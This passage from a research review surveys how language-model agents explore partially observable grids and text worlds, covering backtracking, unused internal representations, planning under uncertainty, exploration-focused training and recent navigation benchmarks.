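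GPT-5's full coverage doesn't show that it explored efficiently. Without inner walls, an agent sweeping back and forth could reveal this grid in under 100 steps, so the 400-step limit allows a lot of backtracking. In a second task, the model had to reach a goal whose position it could see. GPT-5 always reached it, taking 26, 48 and 32 steps on the three layouts, where the shortest routes take 24 to 26. Some of the extra steps are unavoidable, because the agent can't know where the walls are before it sees them. Sandfuchs and colleagues didn't compare GPT-5 with a classical planner that updates its route as the map fills in, which would have shown how many.

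A pilot for *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* also found backtracking, on a similar map that fills in as the agent moves. The model could also see the whole conversation. GPT-OSS-20B backtracked needlessly, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a frontier model at the time, avoided the walls but made the other two mistakes. The models' written reasoning was almost entirely about the next step and rarely mentioned past moves. The researchers gave no error counts. These problems were one reason they kept their main grids fully visible.

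A model can act badly even when it holds the relevant information internally. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, tested three open models on 5 by 5 grids. The agent sees only the four neighbouring cells, keeps access to its earlier observations, and has 24 steps to reach the goal. The models succeeded in 13% to 58% of runs, and 33% to 81% of runs contained a back-and-forth loop.

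Luo and colleagues then trained a linear readout on the models' internal activations to predict how far each move would leave the agent from the goal, treating unseen cells as open. In 34% to 58% of positions, the readout identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The model chose the best move while the readout missed it in at most 1.8%. But the readout was trained on correct answers from 1,200 maps, so it may combine information in a way that the model never does. Pushing the activations along the readout's direction had little consistent effect on the model's choices. An adjustment based on how activations change when a move's value changes influenced them more reliably.

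### Guessing instead of looking

When Park and colleagues replaced the random task names with cooking names, such as "Pasta" and "Tomato Pasta", GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15% to 45%. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25%, but its exploration error rose from 0.18 to 0.24 and its exploitation error fell from 0.09 to 0.02. The names seem to have shifted Gemini toward using what it had already found.

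Familiar objects can also attract a model when they have no use in the task. In one of the fully visible grids of the goal-directedness study, GPT-OSS-20B picked up a key in 17% of runs although there was no door to open. Three quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key.

In *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026) had agents try to reach a coin in a named room of a nine-room grid without knowing how the rooms connect. The prompt may include odds, such as that room 3 is west of room 8 in 83% of maps. Cautious agents didn't receive the odds and planned only as far as the rooms they had seen, while bold agents filled in the missing connections and planned all the way to the coin.

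Both kinds of agent solved similar shares of the problems. Without the odds, the bold agents needed about as many calls to the model as the cautious ones and made many more failed moves. With the odds, the bold agents needed about 40% fewer calls. But the models treated the odds almost as facts, even though a plan that relies on three connections, each present 85% of the time, works on only about 61% of maps. Huang and colleagues' odds were always accurate, so the experiments don't show what happens when the odds are wrong.

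### Training agents to explore first

Ordinary training on task success can make a language model explore less. Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, gave agents no task except to explore text worlds, such as a simulated household, for up to 100 steps. They scored each agent by the share of a prepared list of places, objects and possible actions that it discovered. Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 89.5%, GPT-4.1 49.3%, and three small open models between 22% and 31%. Reinforcement learning on task success lowered the coverage of one small model, Qwen3-4B, from 28.5% to 18.8%, because it taught the model to go straight for a known kind of goal.

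Next, they gave each explorer's notes to the same small model and had it attempt the tasks. Claude Opus 4.5's notes raised its success rate by 8.6 percentage points, while notes from the small open models lowered it by 0.7 to 2.2 points. So exploring first helps only if the explorer is good enough.

Ye and colleagues trained small models to explore by adding one exploration run for every five task runs and rewarding the exploration run for its coverage. The table shows average success rates for Qwen3-4B over three text worlds.

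| Training | Straight to the task | Exploring first |
|---|---|---|
| Task success only | 73.9% | 73.5% |
| Task success and exploration | 77.2% | 79.5% |

More of the gain came from the training than from the extra exploration phase. In failed runs, the share of repeated actions fell from 63% to 25%. The coverage reward works much like an episodic exploration bonus, but it depends on the prepared list, which the agent can't see.

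*Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) also reports this benefit in the same household world. Its agent searched more places than a conventionally trained one but found the target in fewer steps. About half of the conventional agent's invalid actions repeated one that had already failed in the same episode, compared with a quarter for the new agent.

### Models released since mid-2026

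The grid-world studies that compare language models with a random walk tested models from 2024 and 2025, and the newest models in Park and colleagues' work date from early 2026. Evidence on later models comes mostly from related tasks. The clearest evidence is from ARC-AGI-3, where the best of these later models now need fewer actions than most people. The earlier finding that most language models explore no better than chance therefore doesn't describe the best current models.

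Inefficient routes have been a more persistent problem. *Mine Odyssey* (2026) tests navigation in the block-building game Minecraft. GPT-6 Astra completed 85.6% of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 73.9%, while five of the eight models completed fewer than half. The benchmark also reports success weighted by path length, which would equal the success rate if every successful run took the shortest route. It was about 54% for Astra and 50% for Opus 5.5, so on their successful runs the shortest route was, on average, roughly two thirds as long as the one they took. All models did worse indoors.

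A good record also helps in *MNIST-PRO* (2026), where agents move across a canvas that they can see only in part. Free-form text notes didn't stop them from going round in circles, but a structured grid map reduced revisits. About 62% of the moves by GLM-4.6V, an open model, were still to places it had already visited. The Gemini 3 models instead tended to stop searching too early.

Poddar and colleagues report a weaker result for a recent model, Claude Opus 5.5. The model wrote short control programs to find a peg and insert it in a simulated robot task, and it did worse than their own trained policy, which succeeded about 78% of the time. They conclude that frontier models still can't explore by using what they have just observed. This one task is weak evidence for that, because the model also had to interpret camera images and control an arm, and difficulty with either could have caused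 its failures.
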